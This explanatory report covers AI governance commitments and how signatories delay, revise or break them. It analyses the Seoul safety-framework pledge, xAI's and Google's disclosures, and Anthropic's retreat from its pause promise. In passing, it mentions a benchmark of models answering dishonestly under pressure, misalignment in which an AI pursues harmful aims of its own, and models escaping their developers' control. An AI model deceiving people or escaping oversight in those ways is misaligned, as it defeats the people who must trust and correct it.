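# Renegotiation of and Non-Compliance with Shared AI Governance Commitments

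## Signed commitments on AI and how parties delay, change or break them

Governments and companies make a shared commitment on AI when they sign or publicly endorse, together with others, a promise to do something or refrain from it. Most date from November 2023 or later. That month, the British government held an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where the United States, China and others signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. Summits in Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026) produced further declarations. Over the same years, the European Union passed the AI Act, and the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature. The leading AI developers also made joint promises about how they would test their most capable models and when they would hold them back.

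Signatories have since postponed some of these commitments, rewritten others and left a few undone. Only some of these actions broke a promise, and identifying which ones requires knowing what each kind of document obliges its signatories to do.

### Kinds of commitment

Summit declarations, in which governments sign statements of principles and shared aims, are the loosest kind of commitment. They have no legal force, so a government that does nothing to carry one out breaks no law. Fortune (2026) reported that 88 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, adopted the New Delhi Declaration as a non-binding agreement. Standing recommendations by international bodies are not legally binding either. The best known is the Recommendation on AI from the OECD, a forum of mostly wealthy market economies. It has 47 adherents, according to *Data Governance for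 Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Lawyers call such texts soft law, and parts of them can later become binding. The AI Act, for example, uses the OECD's definition of an AI system to help determine which products it covers.

AI developers sign company pledges, often with a government as host. The main example is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese firm Zhipu AI, accepted around the Seoul summit in May 2024; four more joined later. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text, in which each company promised to publish a safety framework, meaning a policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Each also promised to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model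 whose risks it could not keep below them. The commitments are voluntary, and the text contains no penalty for a company that does not meet them.

A code of practice falls between a pledge and a law. The EU has one for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and include those behind chatbots. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act imposes the underlying duties on developers whether or not they sign. Those that sign can use the code to show how they meet these duties.

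*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) identifies only one binding international treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's framework convention, which is meant to keep AI compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each party implements the convention's principles through domestic law and can choose how to deal with private companies. Norway declared that it would apply the principles to companies directly, while Ukraine said it would take "other appropriate measures". Eight of the jurisdictions in the study had negotiated or signed the convention, but none of them took on a duty aimed at general-purpose models by doing so. A treaty can therefore be binding but weak, and the voluntary Seoul pledge is arguably stricter in content.

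The EU's AI Act is a regulation, which national governments and the European Parliament adopt together rather than sign. Once adopted, it binds companies and public authorities in every member state without further consent. It is still a shared commitment, because 27 governments have tied themselves to one set of rules and one timetable, which none of them can change alone.

### Signature and ratification

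With most treaties, signing confirms the text and expresses a state's willingness to continue the process, according to the *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* from the IAEA, the UN-linked nuclear agency that keeps the official copies of several treaties. The state consents to take on the treaty's duties later, when it ratifies. The interval gives a government time to win approval at home and pass any laws the treaty requires.

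The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the general rules for treaties between states. Under Article 18, a state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. The full duty to perform a treaty in good faith, in Article 26, applies only once the treaty is in force.

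A long time can pass between signing a treaty and being bound by it. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States all signed the Council of Europe's AI convention on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. The European Parliament gave its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the Council of Europe (2026) recorded the EU's ratification on 15 May 2026. In October 2026 the Dutch government's Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories and only that one ratification. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, before it takes effect. Britain has signed the convention, and for now its only duty is not to undermine it,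 under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Showing that Britain had breached that duty would require evidence of something much worse than inaction.

### What a party can do about a commitment it no longer wants

Between keeping a commitment and openly breaking it lie several other courses, and parties to AI commitments have already tried most of them.

- Postponement moves the date and leaves the duty as it was. The EU did this in 2026 with the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems.
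- In an agreed amendment, the parties change the text through a procedure they have all accepted. The OECD adopted its Recommendation on AI in 2019 and revised it in 2023–2024 to take account of newer AI, as *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) recounts.
- Unilateral revision means that one party rewrites its own commitment without the others' consent. The AI developer Anthropic did so when it dropped a promise to pause from its safety framework.
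- A party that chooses a narrow reading keeps the words and shrinks what they cover. The Seoul signatories promised to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. A developer that tests only finished models could argue that earlier testing was not appropriate.
- Refusal to renew leaves the old text alone and keeps the party out of its successor. China signed the Bletchley declaration, declined to sign the one at Seoul, and signed again in Paris, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025).
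- Lawful withdrawal is departure by the route that the treaty provides, usually after a period of notice. Since no AI treaty is in force, the nearest example is a proposal: Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months' notice for a treaty that would cap the computing power used to train a model.
- Blocking is the use of a veto or a consensus rule to stop others from adopting or strengthening a commitment. Activists accused Russia and the United States of it in November 2026, when talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons ended with two more years of discussion and no promise of binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).
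- Silent non-compliance needs no announcement at all. Eight of the twenty companies that eventually signed the Seoul commitments had still published no safety framework when *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reviewed them.

Some delays, changes and breaches of AI commitments look alike from outside, but they differ mostly in whether the parties consented. Legislators who vote to move a deadline they set have amended it, whereas a party that lets the same deadline pass on its own has failed to comply.

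An agreed amendment is not a breach, because the parties must comply with the text in force, and they have replaced the old one. Article 39 of the Vienna Convention allows parties to amend a treaty by agreement. Unless a multilateral treaty provides otherwise, Article 40 requires that every contracting state be notified of a proposed amendment and allowed to take part in the negotiation, and a party that stays out of the amendment keeps its old rights and duties towards the rest. If the parties agree to remove everything useful from a commitment, critics may fairly attack the new text as bad policy, but no party has broken its word to another.

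The company pledges made in Seoul allow the signatories' approaches to "evolve", provided that they publish the changes and their reasons. A developer that does so can rewrite its safety framework without anyone else's agreement and still comply with the letter of its pledge. A party to a treaty that changed its commitments this way would normally be in breach.

Refusing a new commitment is different from breaking an existing one. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it, and it would be odd to hold states to a higher standard for a mere declaration. China's undertaking at Bletchley did not change when it stayed out of the Seoul declaration. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that any outcome of the Geneva talks needed the agreement of all member states, and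 that the United States, Israel and Russia opposed binding rules that nearly 100 countries wanted. Those three governments broke no existing rule on autonomous weapons by blocking new ones. Blocking a rule may well do more damage than breaking one, since a broken rule still gives others a standard for judging the breach.

Narrow readings are the hardest to classify. Article 31 of the Vienna Convention requires parties to interpret a treaty in good faith, giving its words their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. A reading can be so narrow that it amounts to non-compliance, even if the party offers an argument for it. Courts or committees can sometimes decide whether a reading of a treaty has gone that far, but signatories of voluntary pledges usually decide for themselves what their wording requires.

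### When breaking a commitment pays

Suppose that a party gains g by breaking a commitment. Others catch it with probability p, and if they do, it loses c, whether through fines, retaliation, lost trade or a damaged reputation. The expected loss is p times c, so breaking pays when

g > p × c

In a hypothetical example, a party gains g = 10 by breaking a commitment and loses c = 30 if it is caught. If the chance of being caught is p = 0.2, the expected loss is 6, so breaking the commitment leaves the party 4 better off. If better checking raises p to 0.5, the expected loss is 15, and the party ends up 5 worse off. The party expects to lose by breaking the commitment whenever p is above g/c, which here is one third. A heavier penalty can have the same effect. If p stays at 0.2, any c above 50 makes the expected loss larger than the gain.

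Checks therefore do not have to be close to certain to catch a cheater. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival powers that agree to pause frontier AI development, and reaches the same condition from a fuller set of payoffs. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if its rival does not find out in time, and 1.0 if the rival does find out and restarts its own programme. Undetected cheating therefore gains 0.7 over pausing, and discovery lowers the cheater's payoff by 2.2, so a detection probability of about 32% is enough to deter. Gan has no evidence for the values behind these payoffs and offers them as an illustration. The model is still useful for what it shows about c. The penalty is the rival's decision to restart, and it deters only because the rival does better by restarting (1.0) than by continuing to pause (0.6). A threat would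 deter little if carrying it out left the punisher worse off than doing nothing. Deterrence also does not guarantee safety, because at the 32% threshold a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68% of the time.

Both p and c are easy to overestimate. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a party trying to hide a violation needs to evade only one part of a system of checks and will pick the part where detection is least likely. If inspectors would catch 90% of violations at declared data centres but only 10% at hidden ones, p is close to 0.1. As for c, Finke expects that great powers violating an AI agreement would mainly suffer damage to their reputations, with only minor material consequences. Someone also has to impose the penalty, but *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, ends its analysis at detection and does not specify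 the response. In the illustrative case, if others catch the party half the time but act on only half of what they catch, the chance of a penalty is 0.25 and the expected loss falls to 7.5, which makes breaking the commitment worthwhile again.

Rivals' behaviour also affects whether a party gains by breaking a commitment. Suppose a developer has promised to finish its safety tests before releasing a model. If it breaks the promise, it has a 0.5 chance of being caught (p) and faces a penalty of 30 (c), so the expected penalty is 15. While its competitors also wait, releasing early gains it only 10, and the commitment holds. Once a competitor has released without testing, the developer loses customers every month it waits, and the gain from releasing early might rise to 18. The commitment then fails, even though nobody has weakened the checks or the penalties. Between states, the equivalent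 of losing customers is losing a lead. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) ranks possible agreements by how much the first side to defect would improve its chance of winning the AI race, and treats the agreement with the smallest improvement as the most stable.

In Gan's model, the rival's conduct instead affects the decision through c. If the rival is already racing, a country gets 0.6 by staying paused and 1.0 by joining the race. That gain of 0.4 is smaller than the 0.7 from cheating on an honest partner, but nothing offsets it, because the model's only penalty is the rival's return to racing, which has already happened. Something similar happened in arms control in 2019, when the United States left the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, citing Russian non-compliance, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation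 of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes.

The cost of complying can also rise through no one's fault, and renegotiation may then leave every party better off than a breach would. Suppose again that p = 0.5 and c = 30, so party A loses 15 on average if it breaks the commitment. A's compliance is worth 12 to party B. At first A would save only 10 by breaking the commitment, so it complies. Then the price of the required tests rises unexpectedly, and the saving doubles to 20. A would now gain 5 on average by breaking the commitment, and B would lose 12. If B instead agrees to drop the most expensive test, A saves 8 and B loses only 5, so both prefer the amendment to a breach. A would also keep the amended commitment, because breaking it would save only 12 more, which is less than the expected penalty of 15.

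This bargain is possible because a breach would damage A's reputation without giving B what A loses, so the two have something to share if they can avoid it. But A knows its own costs better than B does and has an incentive to exaggerate them. A also cannot easily leave by claiming that circumstances have changed. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention allows this only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations still to be performed. A rise in the cost of testing would hardly qualify. Finke suggests that a change might qualify if it gave a state outside the agreement a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members have.

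### What the condition leaves out

The inequality describes a party that can comply, knows what compliance requires, and decides as a single actor. Scholars of international law disagree about how often parties meet these three conditions, and there are reasons to doubt each one in the case of AI commitments.

Some parties cannot do what they promised. The Seoul signatories undertook to keep severe risks below thresholds they set themselves, in a text that also refers to the "evolving state of the science". If no reliable way to measure a certain risk exists, a developer may break its promise despite trying to keep it, and a heavier penalty would only discourage other developers from signing. Money, shared testing tools or a later deadline would help more. Treaty law offers little relief, because Article 61 of the Vienna Convention permanently excuses a party for impossibility only when an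 object indispensable to the treaty has permanently disappeared or been destroyed, which does not cover a shortage of expertise.

Vague wording makes it unclear what a party has promised. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria covering how each company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk. Scores were low, and the commitments were often too vague for a reader to predict what a company would do or tell whether it had kept its word. Even an inspector with complete access to such a company could be unable to identify a violation. For a party that wants to keep its options open, vague drafting is easier than hiding violations and carries no risk of exposure.

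Because of domestic politics, what a country gains from a commitment can differ a good deal from what its current government gains, and the ministers who sign are often out of office when the duties take effect. *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) (roughly, "easy to sign, harder to keep"), published by the Hungarian business site Portfolio, lists what can stand between signing the Council of Europe convention and ratifying it: a vote in parliament, talks between ministries, a legal review and new national rules. It also suggests a self-interested reason for delay. A government gets credit for signing at once, whereas entry into force would set up a conference of the parties to interpret the convention and monitor how members carried it out. Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention, a state cannot use its domestic law to excuse a failure to perform a treaty. However, that rule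 applies only to parties to a treaty in force, and a country whose parliament never votes on ratification does not become a party.

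## The Seoul commitments: which companies published safety frameworks

Every company that signed the Seoul pledge promised to publish a safety framework before the next AI summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. By the end of 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published one, though xAI's final text came more than six months late. This was the easiest of the pledge's promises to check, and it is much harder for outsiders to tell whether the twelve companies kept the others.

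### What the companies signed

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists sixteen signatories. Nine are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others are Cohere (Canada), Mistral AI (France), Naver and Samsung Electronics (South Korea), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates) and Zhipu AI (China). Four more companies joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline. The regulatory news service MLex (2025) named them as Nvidia, Magic and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI.

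The text, as AGORA reproduces it, has eight clauses grouped under three outcomes. Under the first outcome (clauses I to V), companies identify, assess and manage the risks of their most capable models. Clause II requires companies to set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how they chose them, and give examples of what would cross them. In clause IV, companies promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks stay above those thresholds, and must set out the process they would follow. The second outcome (clause VI) is accountability, for which companies assign roles and resources internally. The third (clauses VII and VIII) is transparency towards outsiders, including governments.

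Each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them. It should set them with input from "trusted actors", including, "as appropriate", its home government. According to a closing note, it should be possible to assess whether a company has breached a threshold, which ought to rule out the vaguest wording. In the UK government's announcement, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the pledge but said regulation would have to accompany it.

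### Who published, and when

The Midas Project, a watchdog non-profit, set up a Seoul Commitment Tracker to grade the original sixteen companies against the Paris deadline. Its results of 19 February 2025 showed that ten had not publicly fulfilled every component of the pledge (The Midas Project, 2025). Six companies got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. The risk thresholds were all vague, including those of OpenAI and Microsoft.

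METR, a research non-profit that evaluates frontier models, counted the published frameworks but did not grade them. Its first survey, in August 2024, covered only those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By March 2025, METR (2025) listed twelve, adding those of Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, and a draft from xAI. So apart from xAI, any listed company that missed the deadline did so by weeks at most.

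The two tallies differ because they measure different things. Meta appears on METR's list because it had a framework, but The Midas Project named it among the companies that had fallen short.

The total was still twelve in December, when METR updated *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and replaced xAI's draft with its final text. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. METR counts neither as a framework for severe risks, which leaves eight signatories without one.

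At least two of the six companies still lacked a full published framework in mid-2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies on evidence up to 3 June, found that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had not published a framework. It also urged Mistral to publish a full one and gave it an F for safety frameworks. The institute did not grade the other four, so METR's figure of twelve for December 2025 is more reliable than any figure for late 2026. DeepSeek and Alibaba had no published framework either, but they were not in breach of the pledge because they had not signed it.

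Anyone can check whether a company has published a safety framework, so a company that hasn't is almost certain to be caught. Several companies still published nothing for a year or more, which suggests that the damage to their reputations was small. The duty to publish applies to every signatory, though some may have had a better excuse for not doing so. The commitments cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company that builds no such models could argue that it has no severe risks to write about, but it could have published a page explaining that.

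### xAI's draft, missed date and final text

xAI (2025), Elon Musk's AI company, published its draft on the day of the deadline. The draft applied only to future models "not currently in development", which excluded every version of its chatbot Grok that was then in use or in preparation. Where Seoul called for thresholds, the draft had placeholders. It listed six tests of dangerous knowledge or skill in biology and hacking, each with a limit of "X%" and an example figure, such as 30% on a set of hacking exercises called Cybench. It also left room to release a model that exceeded a limit if the expected benefits outweighed the risks, which is hard to square with clause IV.

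xAI planned to issue an updated version within three months, and xAI repeated the plan in a second draft dated 20 February. The first period ended on 10 May with no new text, as The Midas Project pointed out and Wiggers (2025), in *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*, reported. AIChief's *Elon Musk’s xAI Fails to Deliver Promised AI Safety Report* noted that the company had offered no official explanation. In July, xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, the safety report that usually accompanies a major model, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*.

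The final framework is dated 20 August 2025, 191 days after the Seoul deadline. In it, xAI set two numerical conditions for releasing a model. The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it must give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers under pressure with its answers to neutral questions. The framework no longer included even example limits for the hacking tests. For cyberattacks, xAI relied on training its models to refuse clearly criminal requests because, xAI said, outside testers had found the models less capable than a human professional.

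The AI Lab Watch post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues harmful aims of its own. On its *Trust & Safety* page, xAI says it is committed to safety and that it publishes model cards, safety evaluations and its framework.

Stelling and colleagues point out that Grok 4's results on cyber tests exceeded limits in the February draft, and that xAI then left those limits out of the final version. The limits were examples, and the draft covered only models not yet in development, though the timing looks bad. Stelling and colleagues also treat the missing system card as a breach of xAI's own framework, but the draft stated only that xAI "may publish" such results. The Seoul text supports the complaint better, because its signatories affirmed that they would publicly report what their models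 can and cannot do.

xAI has rewritten the document at least twice since then. xAI's version of 30 December 2025 states that it complies with California's new law on frontier AI. In the version of 30 June 2026, xAI adopted the vocabulary of the EU code of practice and promised to proceed with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. That is firmer than anything in the August text, but the passage on acceptable risk refers to "risk tiers" and safety margins without giving a single number.

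### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google had a framework well before the deadline. The dispute over its conduct is about what it disclosed when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model yet. It launched the model in late March 2025 without a model card, as Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported two weeks later. Google published a card in April. According to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, Google updated the card on 28 April to mention external testers but did not identify them, and none of the technical reports it published up to June stated whether governments had taken part. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) noted that Google had promised a more detailed report with the final version of the model.

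On 29 August, PauseAI's British branch released an open letter in which a cross-party group of 60 parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of a "failure to honour" its commitments. Des Browne, a former defence secretary, warned in a statement quoted by TIME that treating such commitments as optional risked a dangerous race. Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. It added that its models, including Gemini 2.5, undergo rigorous checks by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and by other outside testers.

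In the weaker of its two charges, PauseAI argues that Google broke the spirit of clause I by publishing its first safety report almost a month after the public could use the model. Clause I requires a company to assess risks before deployment, which Google could have done without publishing anything, and clause VII, on transparency, sets no deadline for publication.

The second charge is that Google explicitly violated clause VIII, under which companies must explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments take part in assessing their models. Google could have met this duty in one sentence, even by stating that no government was involved, but it declined to answer reporters who asked. In August, five months after the launch, Google named the British institute but did not name the other testers or say when the tests took place. Google could reply that clause VIII has no deadline and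 does not require names, but it is hard to see how its silence between March and August met the clause.

### Scores for the twelve frameworks

The Midas Project's grades came out within days of the deadline. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, later published a much more detailed assessment. Their criteria were taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and cover four equally weighted areas. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion, and gave firm promises higher scores than phrases such as "we may consider".

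Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, G42 with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. Microsoft and Amazon each had 18%, xAI and Nvidia each had 16%, Magic had 11%, Naver had 10% and Cohere had 8%. The median was 18%.

These figures are low partly because Stelling and colleagues chose an aspirational standard that younger industries would struggle to meet. A fairer comparison is with what AI companies have already written. A framework that copied the best existing answer to every criterion would score 54%, 20 points more than Anthropic's and three times the median. The gap between this combined framework and the median was widest in governance, at 75% to 20%. Banks have had board risk committees and internal auditors for decades, so AI companies could adopt them now. In risk analysis, even the combined framework would score only 39%, perhaps because nobody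 yet knows how to do it well.

The scores are limited because they grade documents rather than conduct, so a careful company with a thin framework scores lower than a careless one with a thorough framework. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which ranked third, a connection the study discloses.

Two companies, xAI and Google DeepMind, revised their frameworks during the study, and both weakened some commitments without clear justification. In its February draft, xAI promised that outside specialists would test its safeguards, but it dropped this promise from the August text. It had also said it "would immediately notify" the police in an emergency, and changed this to "may notify" if it judged that warranted. Google DeepMind had defined one danger level as AI that accelerates AI research, for example to twice the pace of 2020–2024. Its new version replaced that baseline with unspecified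 "historical rates". It also replaced the names of three internal safety councils with "appropriate governance function".

Google DeepMind (2025) said the same revision sharpened its definitions to identify the most critical threats. The Future of Life Institute credits the updated framework with adding coverage of manipulation, misalignment and models used inside the company. But the Seoul text allows companies to change their approach only if they publish their reasons, and a general statement about sharpening does not explain why a figure disappeared. Anthropic made a far larger retreat in February 2026, when it removed its promise to pause unilaterally, but it met this duty by publishing extensive reasons.

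### Which promises an outsider can check

Twelve companies published frameworks, but each framework was also supposed to show how the company meets the other clauses of the pledge, and some do not address them. METR recorded which frameworks contain thresholds for dangerous capabilities, conditions for halting deployment and conditions for halting development. Only six have all three: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Cohere's has none. A missing capability threshold is not automatically a breach, since the Seoul text also lets companies define thresholds by estimated risk or by the strength of safeguards. But a framework with no condition for halting deployment or development does not meet clause IV.

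Public evidence goes further for some clauses than for others.

| Clause | What an outsider can check | What stays inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| I. Assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, during training | Whether the company publishes test results, and when | Whether it ran the tests in time and tried hard enough to find dangerous abilities |
| II. Set thresholds and monitor them | Whether thresholds exist and are measurable | How close unreleased models have come to them |
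| III. Explain how safeguards will keep risk below the thresholds | Whether the explanation exists | Whether the safeguards work, especially those against theft |
| IV. Do not develop or deploy a model above the thresholds | Whether the framework has a stopping rule; sometimes, whether a released model exceeds a published limit | Whether the company ever applied the rule, and what it is developing |
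| V. Keep investing in better risk management | Published research and revised methods | Spending and staff time |
| VI. Assign roles and resources | Named posts and committees | Whether they have any real power |
| VII. Be open about how the above is carried out | What the company has published | Whether it had good reason to withhold the rest |
| VIII. Explain the part outsiders play | Whether an explanation exists | Whether the explanation is complete |

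Outsiders can check in minutes whether a document or an explanation exists, but these are the least consequential parts of the pledge. They can't easily check the promise not to develop a dangerous model, because they may never hear of the systems it covers. If a company has never halted a project, the public record doesn't show whether it built nothing dangerous or ignored its own rule.

Vague wording adds to the difficulty. Eight of the twelve frameworks scored 10% or less for numerical risk thresholds, because they used terms such as "meaningful uplift" without defining how much help to an attacker counts as meaningful. Independent audits could reveal more. Stelling and colleagues gave G42 the highest mark for promising annual external audits. Anthropic also promised outside reviews, but these would check only whether it had followed its procedures, not whether the results were safe. None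 of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

The Seoul text also gave no body the task of judging compliance. The British government keeps the list of signatories, but the commitments do not empower it, or anyone else, to declare a company in breach. Clause VI leaves adherence to each company's internal governance, and clause VIII lets each company decide whether outsiders help check it. Watchdogs and campaigners have judged compliance by their own standards, and their verdicts can diverge widely, so a company that dislikes one can cite another. Stelling and colleagues placed Meta a point above Google DeepMind, whereas AI Lab Watch's scorecard, which also counts research and conduct, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

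California's SB 53 has since required large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Fines run up to $1 million per violation, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Because companies can be fined for not following their own frameworks, they also have a reason to write "may" instead of "will" in them.

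## How AI developers rewrote their promises to pause

Eight months before the Seoul summit, Anthropic promised on its own to hold back models whose safeguards were not ready. The promise was in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. By July 2026, Anthropic had revised the policy eight times and removed the general promise to pause.

### The promise of 2023 and its first exceptions

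Anthropic (2023) sorted AI models into safety levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that the US government sets for work with dangerous pathogens. Each level had its own safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic wrote that adopting the scheme committed it to pause scaling its models, or delay their release, whenever it could build models that it could not yet protect.

The policy also explained how a pause would work. Anthropic would test a model after every fourfold increase in its effective compute (a measure that counts better methods as well as more calculation), and every three months to catch later improvements. It intended the tests to trigger well before a model became dangerous. If a model triggered one and the next level's safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. It could resume if the test proved too cautious, but otherwise had to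 wait for the safeguards. If the model had already passed the next level, staff would lock down its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and executives would consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

Anthropic would loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency", and only in consultation with governments. Its example was a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, at a time when AI could help to stop it. In a footnote, Anthropic refused to relax its safety levels just because other companies' models were equally dangerous, since that would invite a "race to the bottom".

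Thirteen months later, version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dated 15 October 2024, kept the duty to pause training but added a competitor clause, a term that lets a developer relax its safeguards if rivals do not keep similar ones. The clause, also in a footnote, said that Anthropic "might decide to lower" its own requirements if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. The rationale was that Anthropic's models would then add little to the danger. If it did lower its requirements, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The new exception did not require a looming catastrophe, as the 2023 one had, and Anthropic would judge for itself whether a competitor met the conditions.

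In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) lists several ways it failed to meet the letter of version 1.0. For example, it finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six.

The changes of 2025 were smaller. In March, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before it built models belonging to the level below. In May, version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) excluded sophisticated insiders from the thieves that its next security standard had to stop. Anthropic said that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from large numbers of outside users. But it made this change in the same month that it first applied the standard,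 just as the requirement came due.

### What version 3.0 removed

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic completely rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The third version separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its own plans include keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic moved the stronger safeguards, such as security good enough to stop most attempts at theft by states, into the recommendations. It will argue for these but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

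Anthropic replaced the pause with publishing requirements. Every three to six months, it must issue a Risk Report that assesses the danger from its models and explains why it is going ahead. It must also maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists what it calls public goals rather than hard commitments. It has met at least some of these goals. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met one in October 2026, almost three months early, by building an automated system that looks for ways around its biological-weapons filters.

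The remaining duty to delay is in an appendix on competitors and covers only "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined as able to compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model, it must hold its own back until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. This duty ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic must match the rivals' standard before proceeding. If one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to catch up, but not necessarily to delay.

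The appendix does not require Anthropic to delay in a close race against one careless competitor, the situation it says it is preparing for. Anthropic also now has more freedom to proceed when it is unsure what its competitors are doing. The 2024 clause kept the safeguards in place unless Anthropic found that a rival had dispensed with them. The appendix requires a delay only if there is clear or strong evidence about other companies' models, including unreleased ones, and Anthropic concedes that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell.

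Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In version 3.1, of 2 April, it added that it remained free to pause in other circumstances and would "strongly consider" doing so. Version 3.2 gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the company's management, the power to request external review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. This strengthened oversight, since version 3.0 had required such reviews only for heavily redacted reports on highly capable models. Version 3.3 mainly adjusted the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons.

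In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dated 8 July 2026, Anthropic says it would not treat the threshold for automated AI research as crossed if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic wants the threshold to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend may simply continue. But a model now counts as highly capable only if it crosses this threshold, so this clarification also narrows the cases in which Anthropic must delay.

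### Anthropic's argument, premise by premise

The policy's main justification starts from the claim that catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. This is true, but Anthropic already knew it in 2023, when it declined to treat rivals' models as an excuse. The claim supports relaxing safeguards against misuse better than it supports relaxing other safeguards. An attacker who can already get help from a rival's unguarded model gains little from a second one. But each model that might escape its developer's control adds a new danger, however many such models already exist.

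Anthropic then argues that a lone pause would let less careful companies take the lead. The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the others. Anthropic acknowledges that this had not yet happened. Whether it would depends on how far behind the pausing company fell and how others reacted. A pause by a leading developer might persuade governments that the danger was real, and they might restrain its rivals. Every company that considers itself more careful than average, which is probably most of them, can also make the same argument, and if they all act on it, nobody pauses. That is a good reason for rules that cover everyone. Scientific American reported that Anthropic has itself suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing development, which would need the leading labs to take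 part.

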